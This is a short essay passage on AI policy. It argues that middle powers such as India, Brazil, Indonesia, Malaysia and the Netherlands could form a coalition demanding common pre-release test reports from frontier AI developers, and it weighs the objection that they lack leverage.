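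Some researchers think countries outside the two leading AI powers should begin an agreement without them. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed a coalition that would grow until it had enough weight to deter a superpower from racing ahead. Finland and Norway attempted something similar in September 2026 when they led a declaration on mandatory testing, though neither the United States nor China signed it.

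One objection is that these countries lack leverage. They have no comparable frontier developers, most of them depend on American chips, and a company could respond to a strict rule by withdrawing its model. Brazil, for example, might lose a useful product while the developer continued as before. The United States could also offer one member cheaper chips in return for leaving the coalition.

The objection is strong against any one country but weaker against a well-chosen group. India, Brazil and Indonesia have nearly two billion people between them. If they all demanded the same evidence of testing before release, a developer could write one report for all three and would lose a huge market by refusing. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, and the UAE invests in AI developers. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines and memory that chipmakers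 would struggle to replace.

BRICS would be a poor base for this coalition, because Russia could block it and BRICS members vote less alike on military AI than other UN members do. A group of willing hosts and large markets could form more easily around one modest duty, such as a common test report. The group would still learn about some models too late, because developers use their strongest systems internally before they sell them.
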